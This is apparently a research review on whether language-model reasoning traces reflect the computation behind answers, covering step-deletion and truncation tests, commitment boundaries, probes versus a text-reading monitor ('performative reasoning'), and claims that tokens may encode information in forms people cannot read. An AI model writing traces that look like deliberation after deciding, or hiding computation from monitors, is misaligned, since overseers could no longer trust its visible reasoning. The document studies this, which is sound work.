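Nikankin and colleagues tested five reasoning models on MATH-500 and on HARP, a larger collection of competition problems, using raw traces divided into sentences. The cores contained 18–31% of the steps in the prefix, depending on the model and benchmark. This is better evidence for the case than the 46% from short traces, because the model could not copy the answer. But it leaves out traces that stopped working once the steps stating the answer were removed, which may be the ones that needed more of their text.

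The order of deletion had little effect on the size of the cores. The best method ranked steps by their influence on later text, calculated from inside the model. Deleting steps in random order left cores of 22–33%, only slightly larger than the best method's. Unlike the random baseline in Chowdhury and Manocha's study, this random-order deletion checked each removal and reversed it if the remaining steps failed. The small difference suggests that many traces contain several small subsets that are enough. Finding one doesn't show that the model relied on its steps.

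### The probability of necessary and sufficient cause

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, let the model write new steps after a change to its reasoning. They adapt a measure from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. A cause is sufficient if adding it would bring about the outcome, and necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it. Here the outcome is the correct answer.

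Let S be the original trace. To test step s_t, the researchers keep the steps before it, replace s_t with a different step, and have a model write a new continuation. This gives an altered trace S′. The probability of necessary and sufficient cause, or PNS, is

PNS = P(A_S = y and A_{S′} ≠ y)

where A_S is the answer that follows from S. The formula gives the probability that the original trace leads to the correct answer and the altered one doesn't. If the original trace always leads to the correct answer, this simplifies to

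PNS = 1 − P(A_{S′} = y)

The researchers estimate it from k rollouts:

PNS ≈ 1 − (1/k) Σ V(S′_j)

V is a language model's score for the altered trace, based on whether the trace is coherent and logically sound and whether its answer is right. If nine of ten rollouts get full marks and one gets zero, PNS is 0.1.

The pruning procedure first checks that the trace gives the correct answer. It then goes through the steps in order and drops those whose probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is below a threshold. The new continuation must differ in meaning from the removed text, so the model can't write the same step again.

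In the nine-step example, step 6 would probably get a low PNS, because if the model wrote something else at that point, it could still find 19 from the size of the number. A low score therefore means that the model can recover without the step, not that the other written steps are enough. A model that is better at mathematics recovers more often, so the same step can appear less necessary.

The table shows results for traces from two reasoning models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the replacement steps for QwQ-32B-Preview's traces, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote them for DeepSeek-R1's. Each paragraph of a trace counts as one step.

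| Model and benchmark | Steps before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GSM8K | 23.9 → 3.0 | 93.3% → 97.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 | 50.3 → 11.0 | 87.6% → 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME | 108.7 → 76.7 | 43.3% → 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K | 6.7 → 3.2 | 99.0% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 29.7 → 6.1 | 93.2% → 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 157.8 → 68.3 | 79.2% → 92.6% |

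On MATH-500, nearly four fifths of the steps were removed for both QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, the reduction was smaller, at 29% for QwQ-32B-Preview and 57% for DeepSeek-R1. Chowdhury and Manocha also found that less could be removed on harder questions.

Deleting steps can't explain the rise in accuracy, because the procedure prunes only traces that already give the correct answer. The gain must come from another part of the process, perhaps from the new text that the second model writes. The procedure also requires the correct answer beforehand, so these results don't show that a model could shorten its reasoning on a new question without losing accuracy. Yu and colleagues mainly use the pruned traces as examples and training data for other models.

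### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, alter a step by adding a random nonzero integer between −3 and 3 to each number in it, which keeps the wording and length nearly the same. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it.

They cut the trace right after the step and measure the probability of y*, the answer that the full trace gives. They compare the original step s with its altered version s′ under two conditions. In one, the earlier steps are intact. In the other, the researchers have changed the numbers in those steps too. The True-Thinking Score, or TTS, averages the two effects:

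TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | intact context, s) − P(y* | intact context, s′)| + |P(y* | altered context, s) − P(y* | altered context, s′)| )

The intact context shows whether the answer depends on this step when the earlier steps are sound, while the altered context shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when those steps are unreliable.

Step 8 of the nine-step example shows why the second condition helps. The probabilities of 19 below are invented for illustration:

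| | Context intact | Context altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original step 8 ("so 19 bits") | 98% | 80% |
| Altered step 8 ("so 21 bits") | 96% | 10% |
| Effect | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The TTS is (0.02 + 0.70)/2 = 0.36. Leave-one-out necessity would be close to zero, because step 6 already gives 19. When the earlier numbers are changed, step 6 no longer gives 19, so the score can detect a step that duplicates another.

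Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if its TTS is 0.005 or less, which means that changing the step moves the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, about 35% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, were decorative, compared with nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, though not in strict order of size.

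A few steps had very large effects. In AIME traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average score was about 0.03, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. High and low scores were mixed throughout the traces. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, a model found the side of an octagon to be about 4.142 inches, wrote "Wait", and recalculated it with more decimal places. Every step of the recalculation scored below 0.005.

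To test the scores, Zhao and colleagues removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH and asked the model for the answer again. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This shows that the scores distinguish the steps that matter to the finished text. However, a step that states the answer is likely to score highly, so the pruned trace may still contain an answer for the model to copy. The researchers also used the scores to train models on shorter traces and to steer a model toward using a particular step.

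Scoring a step by cutting the trace right after it can understate the importance of early steps. After step 1, "There are five digits," the model may hardly ever answer 19, whether the count is five or six. The step's score is then close to zero, even though step 6 depends on the digit count. Zhao and colleagues report that later steps tend to have higher scores, which fits this concern. Some steps that they count as decorative may be premises whose effect appears only later.

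Altering a sentence can also have a small effect because the model corrected the error. Given "5 × 4 = 21", for example, a model may continue with 20 instead. A small effect therefore doesn't show whether the original sentence had little influence or the model used it and repaired the altered version.

The formula measures the size of a step's effect but not its direction, so a misleading step, such as one in the abandoned branches that Feng and colleagues removed, can score highly even though the model would do better without it. Zhao and colleagues intend this, since they want to know whether the model used a step. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a short correct trace should include the step.

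### How far the results extend

The traces that Chowdhury and Manocha studied average about 7 to 14 steps, far fewer than many raw traces. The prompts asked models to write numbered steps, and the resulting traces may resemble finished solutions more than searches. This is clearest for GPT-5, because OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning traces, according to *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The steps available for deletion must therefore have come from text that GPT-5 wrote for the user.

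Longer traces seem to contain even more removable text. Nikankin and colleagues' small cores came from raw traces, and so did the results in *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025). Researchers there removed low-entropy steps, whose wording the model could easily predict. A distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model kept its accuracy of 74% with 80% of these steps removed. With 90% removed, accuracy fell to 68%, or to 70% when a placeholder marked each gap, so a model may need some sign that steps are missing.

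Results from single questions may not apply when a model works on a task over several turns. Li and colleagues tested eight models on tasks in which the model calls software tools and receives further instructions. They deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns but kept the actions and their results. One model's success rate fell by 51.3 percentage points, while another's rose by 3.9. Size didn't explain the difference, since three models with 32 billion parameters differed by as much as 51.5 points. The result shows that one model may need earlier reasoning that another can do without. But Li and colleagues removed all of that reasoning and didn't test keeping a small part, which might have been enough.

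A more basic limit is that greedy deletion tests each subset of steps against an answer the model has already reached. Even from a perfectly reliable minimal core, we would learn only which steps to keep after the search. A small subset can therefore be enough to support the answer even if the model had to explore more widely to find it.

A subset of steps can also preserve the answer without preserving a valid argument. In another of Chowdhury and Manocha's examples, the question is whether a person would need a passport to fly from New York to Paris. The full trace includes the statements that the cities are in different countries, that the flight is therefore international, and that international travel generally requires a passport. A model given only the last of these statements would probably still answer yes, because it has already learned where Paris is. The deletion test would then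 count the step about the cities' locations as removable, even though a person checking the argument would find it missing.

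## The case that the answer is settled before the trace ends

Truncation tests keep only the beginning of a trace, whereas deletion tests can keep steps from anywhere in it, including late ones that state the answer. Researchers stop the trace after each step, make the model answer, and find the first step where that answer matches the one it gives after the full trace. Several studies place this step well before the end, which would mean that much of the remaining text doesn't affect the answer.

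### Truncating the nine-step example

Suppose we cut the trace about the binary length of 66666 at each step, force the model to answer, and get these answers. The figures are only illustrative.

| Steps kept | Forced answer | Probability of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30% |
| 1 | 19 | 52% |
| 1–2 | 20 | 20% |
| 1–3 | 20 | 5% |
| 1–4 | 20 | 35% |
| 1–5 | 19 | 88% |
| 1–6 | 19 | 97% |
| 1–7 | 19 | 97% |
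| 1–8 | 19 | 99% |
| 1–9 | 19 | 99% |

Researchers have used different rules to decide when the model settled on 19. Zhai and colleagues use the first correct forced answer, which comes after step 1, even though the model then goes back to 20. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use the last change of answer, which comes at step 5. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use the largest rise in confidence, also at step 5, where the probability of 19 rises from 35% to 88%.

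The number 19 doesn't appear in the trace until step 6, but after step 5 the model can add 3 and 16 without writing the sum, so if forced to answer then, it can give 19 before the trace reaches it. Truncation also favors whichever derivation comes first. Steps 7 and 8 could produce 19 on their own, but they count as unnecessary because they come after the answer has settled.

### The redundancy ratio

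Zhai and colleagues define the redundancy ratio of a correct trace as

ρ = 1 − k*/N

where N is the number of steps and k* is the smallest number of opening steps that leads to a correct forced answer. In the example, k* is 1 and ρ is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. Counting up to the last change of answer would give 1 − 5/9, or about 0.44.

They collected 2,520 traces from four models on 60 GSM8K and 150 MATH-500 problems, and calculated the ratio for the 1,880 traces that ended in a correct answer. For the last column below, another model, gpt-4o-mini, read the same partial traces and gave the answers.

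| Model and benchmark | Average steps | Median k* | ρ, own answers | ρ, gpt-4o-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
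| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

When the models answered from their own traces, the ratio ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight conditions, the median trace needed only its first step. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the ratio still ranged from 46% to 85%.

If one step is enough, ρ equals 1 − 1/N, so it depends only on the number of steps in the trace, N. On GSM8K, QwQ-32B needed 1.2 steps on average and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B needed 1.5. Their ratios differ by 25 percentage points mainly because QwQ wrote about four times as many steps.

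A minority of traces also needed far more steps than the median. For Qwen3 on MATH-500, the median k* was 1 but the mean was 9.1. One DeepSeek-R1 trace, which converts a number between bases, needed all 45 of its steps because each made a new substitution. At the other extreme, R1 wrote 86 steps about the domain of log x². The first step established that x can't be zero, which was enough for the answer. The later steps derived the same result repeatedly and discussed whether "log" meant the natural logarithm.

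The rule of stopping at the first correct answer probably makes the ratios too high. Datta and colleagues found that forced answers often changed for one to three sentences and then changed back. This happened about three to six times per trace on mathematics problems with numeric answers. A correct answer that appeared during one of these changes would set k*, even if the model was about to return to a wrong answer.

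### Answering without a trace

Zhai and colleagues start at k = 1, so their results don't show whether the first step supplied the answer or the model could have answered without it. In one of their examples, about seating people around a circle, the first of 141 steps only sets up a counting method, yet the forced answer is already correct.

Datta and colleagues include the missing baseline by asking for an answer before the trace as well as after every sentence. They tested Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B. The answer stayed the same throughout in 50–68% of traces on multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, but in only 8–31% of traces on numeric mathematics problems. Removing the whole trace lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by about 60 on numeric problems.

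A 60-point drop means that Qwen3-4B can solve without a trace at most about 40% of the numeric problems it solves with one. In Zhai and colleagues' six one-step conditions, the first step was enough in at least half of the correct traces. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and problems, but it suggests that the ability to answer immediately could explain much of the one-step result, though probably not all. Some first steps, like the one about log x², already contain most of the solution.

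Models can answer many multiple-choice questions without a trace. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, on five multiple-choice benchmarks. When forced to answer, the models were correct 53.4% of the time with no trace, 65.5% with a limit of 500 tokens and 71.7% with a limit of 1,500. With full traces they reached 76.9%, so about half of the gain came within the first 500 tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting questions. A model's immediate answer matched its usual answer on 67% of questions, and on about two thirds, reasoning mainly raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

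Even when a model can answer without a trace, the trace may still affect its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 pairings of model and dataset. Inserting incorrect reasoning changed more answers, including more than half of every model's answers on an anachronism-spotting task, where reasoning added the least to accuracy.

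*OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models, when cut off very early, continue reasoning in the answer section, so a correct answer might come from reasoning written after the cut. Zhai and colleagues limited such reasoning by supplying the opening of the answer and allowing at most 64 more tokens.

### When another model reads the same steps

The redundancy ratio fell to between 31% and 60% when gpt-4o-mini gave the answers. The largest gap was 60 percentage points, for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at getting an answer from text in its own style.

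The models also received different prompts, and only the prompt for gpt-4o-mini restricted it to the reasoning provided. A reasoning model might work out missing steps internally, or answer from the question alone. Greater mathematical ability can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 is by far the largest of the four models and had gaps of only 11 and 20 points.

Wang and colleagues show why the reader's own ability matters. They gave partial traces to Jev, a model that chooses among answer options without writing any reasoning. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Jev scored 75.8%, 4.1 points higher than the models that wrote the traces. But Jev scored 68.0% from the question alone, so the trace added about 8 points to its accuracy, compared with about 18 for the original models. To measure how much a partial trace contributes to a reader's answer, researchers therefore need the reader's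 score without it. Zhai and colleagues don't give this score for either reader.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues excluded traces for questions the model answered correctly without reasoning. They also kept only traces that raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested three models on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

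The commitment boundary is the step at which the forced answer jumps to the final answer and afterwards stays there. Scalena and colleagues locate it at the sentence i with the largest rise in confidence:

i* = the i that maximizes p_i − p_{i−1}

where p_i is the model's confidence after sentence i. Their main text defines p_i as confidence in whichever answer is most probable, but an appendix uses the probability of the first token of the final answer. If p_i covers any answer, the largest jump could be toward a wrong one. In practice, confidence stayed high after the boundary, and the forced answers there were almost always the final answer.

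In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest jump was a median of 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged suddenly. Depending on the benchmark, the boundary came after 43–68% of the tokens for gpt-oss-20b and after only 13–23% for gemma-4-26B. These early boundaries are better evidence than the one-step results from Zhai and colleagues, because the models got these questions wrong without a trace. However, they apply only to the questions left after filtering. Scalena and colleagues also discarded traces in which a different forced answer began with the same token as the final answer, which removed more than half of Gemma's AIME traces.

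Before the boundary, models often reached tentative answers that they later dropped. A tentative answer counted only if the model's confidence had passed the midpoint between its level without a trace and its level with the full trace. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, such answers had an average probability of 0.69. Traces containing them averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. When the model answered the same question several times, many of the same tentative answers came up again. These results fit the view that exploring helps produce the answer, but in them most of the exploration comes before the boundary.

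### Changing the numbers on either side of the boundary

To test the two sides of the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces, raising or lowering them by a whole number from 1 to 5, and then forced an answer. They removed all the text after the boundary when the changed numbers came before it, but kept the full trace when the changed numbers came after it.

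| Share of numbers altered | Answers unchanged, numbers before the boundary | Answers unchanged, numbers after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Altering numbers before the boundary did much more damage, but the comparison favors this result. In the nine-step example, the first condition would keep only steps 1 to 5 and might change "three bits" to "four bits", leaving the model no later steps from which to recover 19. The second condition would alter only steps 6 to 9, so the original derivation would still be there. For a fairer comparison, researchers could alter the early numbers and leave the later text in place.

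Altering half of the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers. The model may have copied an altered final answer, for example if step 9 became "The answer is 21". The experiment therefore supports the claim that the text up to the boundary is usually enough for the answer, but not the claim that the model ignores the later text.

### When the text reveals the answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked whether a person reading the trace could tell that the model had settled on an answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires more steps of reasoning. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

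- A probe, which is a small classifier, predicted it from the model's hidden states.
- The model gave a forced answer.
- A separate language model, the monitor, read the text so far and judged which answer the reasoning model had settled on, if any.

If the probe is accurate much earlier than the monitor, the model could already give its answer while the text still reads as if the model were deciding. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. Their performativity rate is the average difference between the slopes of the two accuracy curves. For example, suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the trace while the monitor's rises from 15% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.80, so the rate is 0.70.

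| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Forcing answers gave a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend on the probe. In one MMLU-Redux trace, about the term "New World Order", the probe put more than 90% on one option from the start. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

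A rate near zero means that the two accuracies rise at about the same pace, but one can still be higher than the other. If the probe were always 20 points more accurate than the monitor, the slopes would match and the rate would be zero. The monitor's instructions to give no answer when the text was unclear could also widen the gap, and may account for some of the delay.

### Difficulty or model family

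Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on difficulty. Both large models had lower rates of it on GPQA-Diamond than on the easier MMLU-Redux. Smaller distilled R1 models, for which the same questions are harder, showed a smaller gap between probe and monitor on MMLU-Redux. The rates also depended on the model, since the two large models had nearly equal rates on MMLU-Redux but very different rates on GPQA-Diamond.

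Scalena and colleagues argue that model family affects where the boundary falls more than difficulty does. Across their benchmarks, the boundary varied by 10 points for Gemma and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, but Gemma's latest average came 20 points before the earliest gpt-oss average.

The studies measured different things, which makes the two claims easier to reconcile. A model that reaches its answer early and immediately writes it down would have an early commitment boundary but little performative reasoning. Scalena and colleagues also removed questions that the models could answer without a trace, which are probably the easy recall questions that produced Boppana and colleagues' highest rates. The remaining questions vary less in difficulty.

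Zhai and colleagues' results, which include easy questions, show that redundancy varies with both difficulty and model. From the easiest to the hardest MATH-500 problems, the redundancy ratio fell by 10 to 27 points, depending on the model. On the hardest problems, it differed by 39 points between models, which difficulty can't explain because the models were given the same problems.

The kind of question may also matter. Datta and colleagues found that forced answers never changed in 39% of traces on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, even though accuracy was only 5.2%. That share was lower on easier numeric mathematics problems for every model they tested. So an answer can be settled from the start because the model has no useful way to improve it.

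### Checks that change nothing this time

A late check can be worthwhile even if it usually leaves the answer unchanged. In Kang and colleagues' study, most checks after a first answer left it unchanged, but stopping Qwen3-8B at the first answer lowered its accuracy by about four points.

Truncation studies can miss the benefit of late checks because they find the settling point in hindsight. A check that overturns the answer counts as necessary, since the last change comes at or after it, while one that confirms the answer counts as unnecessary. That result isn't available until the model has made the check.

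Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, measured when the answer settles in Qwen3.5-9B's traces by forcing an answer every 2,048 tokens. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the tokens came after the point from which every forced answer matched the final one; on a broader set, 64% did. Cutting each trace at that point would have kept every answer, but the point can be identified only in hindsight. Stopping instead as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by up to 9.2 percentage points, because some answers that looked settled were wrong and the model would have corrected them later.

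In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, the question was about Python 3, but the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. If the trace had ended a few steps earlier, the wrong answer would have appeared settled.

Models also seem to reconsider more when they are less certain. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. This difference suggests that the model doesn't write such steps purely out of habit. However, Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between the timing of these steps and changes in the probe's confidence.

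Late checks may be useful, but that doesn't justify every long ending. One or two independent checks might catch most of the errors the model can find, while dozens of repetitions, as in the trace about log x², may catch few more. To decide how many checks are worthwhile, researchers would need to know how often each additional check corrects a wrong answer.

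## The case that the meaning of the text does not carry the reasoning

If deleting or altering a step changes a model's answer, this shows only that the answer depends on the step's tokens. The obvious explanation is that the model used what the step states, but the tokens might instead store information in a form that differs from their meaning in English, or just let the model do more computation before it answers.

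### Traces as state

Levy and colleagues state this view most strongly. They separate reasoning tokens, which the model takes as input, from reasoning text, which is what a person gets by reading those tokens as English. On their account, the tokens are the state of a computation, meaning whatever the next run of the model needs to continue, and a state doesn't have to describe how it came about.

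Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. The first is C_0 = 1, and each later one comes from those before it:

C_n = Σ C_i C_{n−1−i}, for i from 0 to n − 1

To find the sixth number, the program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, one number per run. It gets 42 from 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1, but it doesn't write down this calculation. Another program could compute two numbers in each run and write down only the second. A third could add 10 to everything it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads a number back. It would work just as well, even though its "15" would mean 5, not fifteen.

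A trace could therefore leave out most of the computation, and its words could function differently for the model than for a reader. Levy and colleagues suggest that even a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something else. Their example proves that such a code is possible, but they leave open whether language models use one. They see a reason to doubt it, because models learn from vast amounts of ordinary language, and a private code might go against that training or take extra computation.

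*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, criticises work that equates a trace's length with thinking effort. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus calls the science "far from settled". He contrasts Apple researchers' reports of an "Illusion of Thinking" and a "complete accuracy collapse" with reasoning models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Success on hard problems doesn't show what the text contributes, because a model can give a correct answer after an incorrect trace.

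### Training on traces from the wrong maze

Traces in ordinary language are hard to check mechanically. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, instead trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training trace recorded a run of A*, a standard search algorithm that gives every square n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

In A* search, g(n) is the number of moves from the start to square n, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from n to the goal, ignoring walls. A* keeps a list of squares to explore, repeatedly takes the one with the lowest g(n) + h(n), and adds its open neighbours to the list. The trace records each addition and removal. A program replayed these operations and accepted a trace only if all were legal and led to the path the model gave.

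The researchers then trained other models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the trace of a different maze. The table shows results on new mazes of the kind used in training. "Loop-free" mazes have exactly one route between any two open squares, while the others have randomly placed walls.

| Mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
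| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | – |
| Loop-free | Right maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Loop-free | Wrong maze | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Right maze | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Wrong maze | 89.1% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning on correct paths didn't reliably make traces more valid. It raised the accuracy of the random-walls model trained on the right traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corresponding loop-free model gained about ten points of accuracy, and its share of valid traces stayed near 98%.

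The swapped traces were unrelated to the maze being solved, so they were no use for storing intermediate results. The finding therefore differs from Levy and colleagues' claim, in which the tokens do carry the state. The comparison doesn't distinguish between two possible explanations. The model may work out the path in its hidden states while it writes irrelevant text, or learning to write A* traces may have taught it something general about mazes, which would help even if it wrote no trace during the test.

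### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, carried out a similar test on arithmetic. They used iGSM, a program that generates word problems along with a graph of which quantities depend on which. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine), each salt marsh has three more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. Each estuary has two walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23:

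1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
3. Glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which becomes 16
5. Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 336, which becomes 14

The walruses play no part. A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

- Every name it uses has an earlier definition.
- Each definition uses exactly the quantities that the graph prescribes.
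- The arithmetic is right.
- The last step defines the quantity in the question.

If step 4 used A + w, the result would still be 16 because A and Q are equal, but the trace would fail the second check. The checks don't cover which operation combines the quantities, so a valid trace can still end in a wrong answer.

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on valid traces that contained no unnecessary steps. The training problems needed up to 15 operations and the test problems up to 23, with 4,096 test problems at each level.

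| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid trace | Correct answers with a trace that looks sound but misuses the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 92.5% | 5.9% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 68.4% | 16.2% |

On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of correct answers followed an invalid trace, although the models were trained only on valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything. About half of these invalid traces, or 16.2% of correct answers, had correct format and arithmetic, and the error showed only when the trace was compared with the problem. Nearly all the others failed because the program couldn't parse them. Some of those may have had only a formatting error, so 16.2% is the more reliable estimate of how often a correct answer followed a mistaken derivation.

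A correct answer after a wrong step also doesn't prove that the model found the answer in another way. Different quantities can have the same value, as A and Q do. Zeros also spread through multiplication, so a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. Puduppully and colleagues say that their experiments don't measure whether a trace is a faithful record of the computation.

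They also trained models on damaged traces. For some models, they shuffled all the tokens in the first part of each trace together, making that part unreadable.

| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
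| From a different problem | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Here, swapped traces were no better than no trace, the opposite of the maze result. One possible reason is that a model can search a maze partly in parallel, while each step of a long calculation needs the result of the step before. In any case, extra text alone wasn't enough for the longer problems. Li, Cao and colleagues' results with damaged training traces also suggest this, since wrong digits hurt a much larger model less than steps from other problems did.

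The shuffled traces may support Levy and colleagues' claim that a model can use information in a form people can't read, because the shuffled block still contained the right names and values. But the model may not have needed the block. Even models trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, and 30% of a 15-operation trace is at most about five sentences. The model could have worked out most of that part internally and used the readable text for the rest.

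### Padding in the training traces

Earlier researchers found that models wrote the shortest possible solutions to iGSM problems. They took this as evidence of planning, because the models seemed to pick out only the quantities they needed. But the training traces were also as short as possible. Puduppully and colleagues replaced all or most of them with padded traces, which computed every quantity in the problem. The results below are for problems with 15 operations.

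| Padded share of training traces | Unneeded quantities per trace | Traces with no unneeded quantity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 1.20 | 73.9% |
| 100% | 2.45 | 40.2% |

The problems had an average of 2.66 unneeded quantities, and 37.8% had none. The model trained only on padded traces therefore computed almost everything it could.

Even the model trained on minimal traces was not fully selective. Its training questions were always about the last quantity in a chain, so working through to the end of the chain looked the same as computing only what the question needed. When the question was about an earlier quantity in 20-operation problems, the share of correct answers that had padded traces rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant statements, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. When the question was only about the number of salivary glands, the extra steps were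 usually for the number of organs, and almost never for the number of walruses. More than 90% of correct answers still had no padding, so the model usually adjusted to the new question.

### Filler tokens

If chains of thought help because of the extra computation, meaningless tokens should help too. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots and found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) then showed that small transformers can learn to use dots, but only after special training on tasks they can split into parallel parts.

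Newer models benefit from filler tokens without such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. The paper's own tests used two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. A typical prompt contained a question, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, then a row of dots, then the space for the answer. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on adding a given number to one fact and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations, but by only three points on sums of two facts.

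Brauer and colleagues then looked for the intermediate results at the dots by converting each hidden state directly into probabilities for the next token, a technique called the logit lens. The first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were there but the sum was missing. The researchers also copied the cached results at 100 dots from one question into another. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The hidden states at the dots therefore carried information about the particular question, even though the dots looked the same for every question.

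These results show that a model can do useful computation while writing meaningless text, but they don't show that ordinary traces work the same way. In the systems of equations, the values at the dots appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it, so the written numbers matched the computation much more closely.

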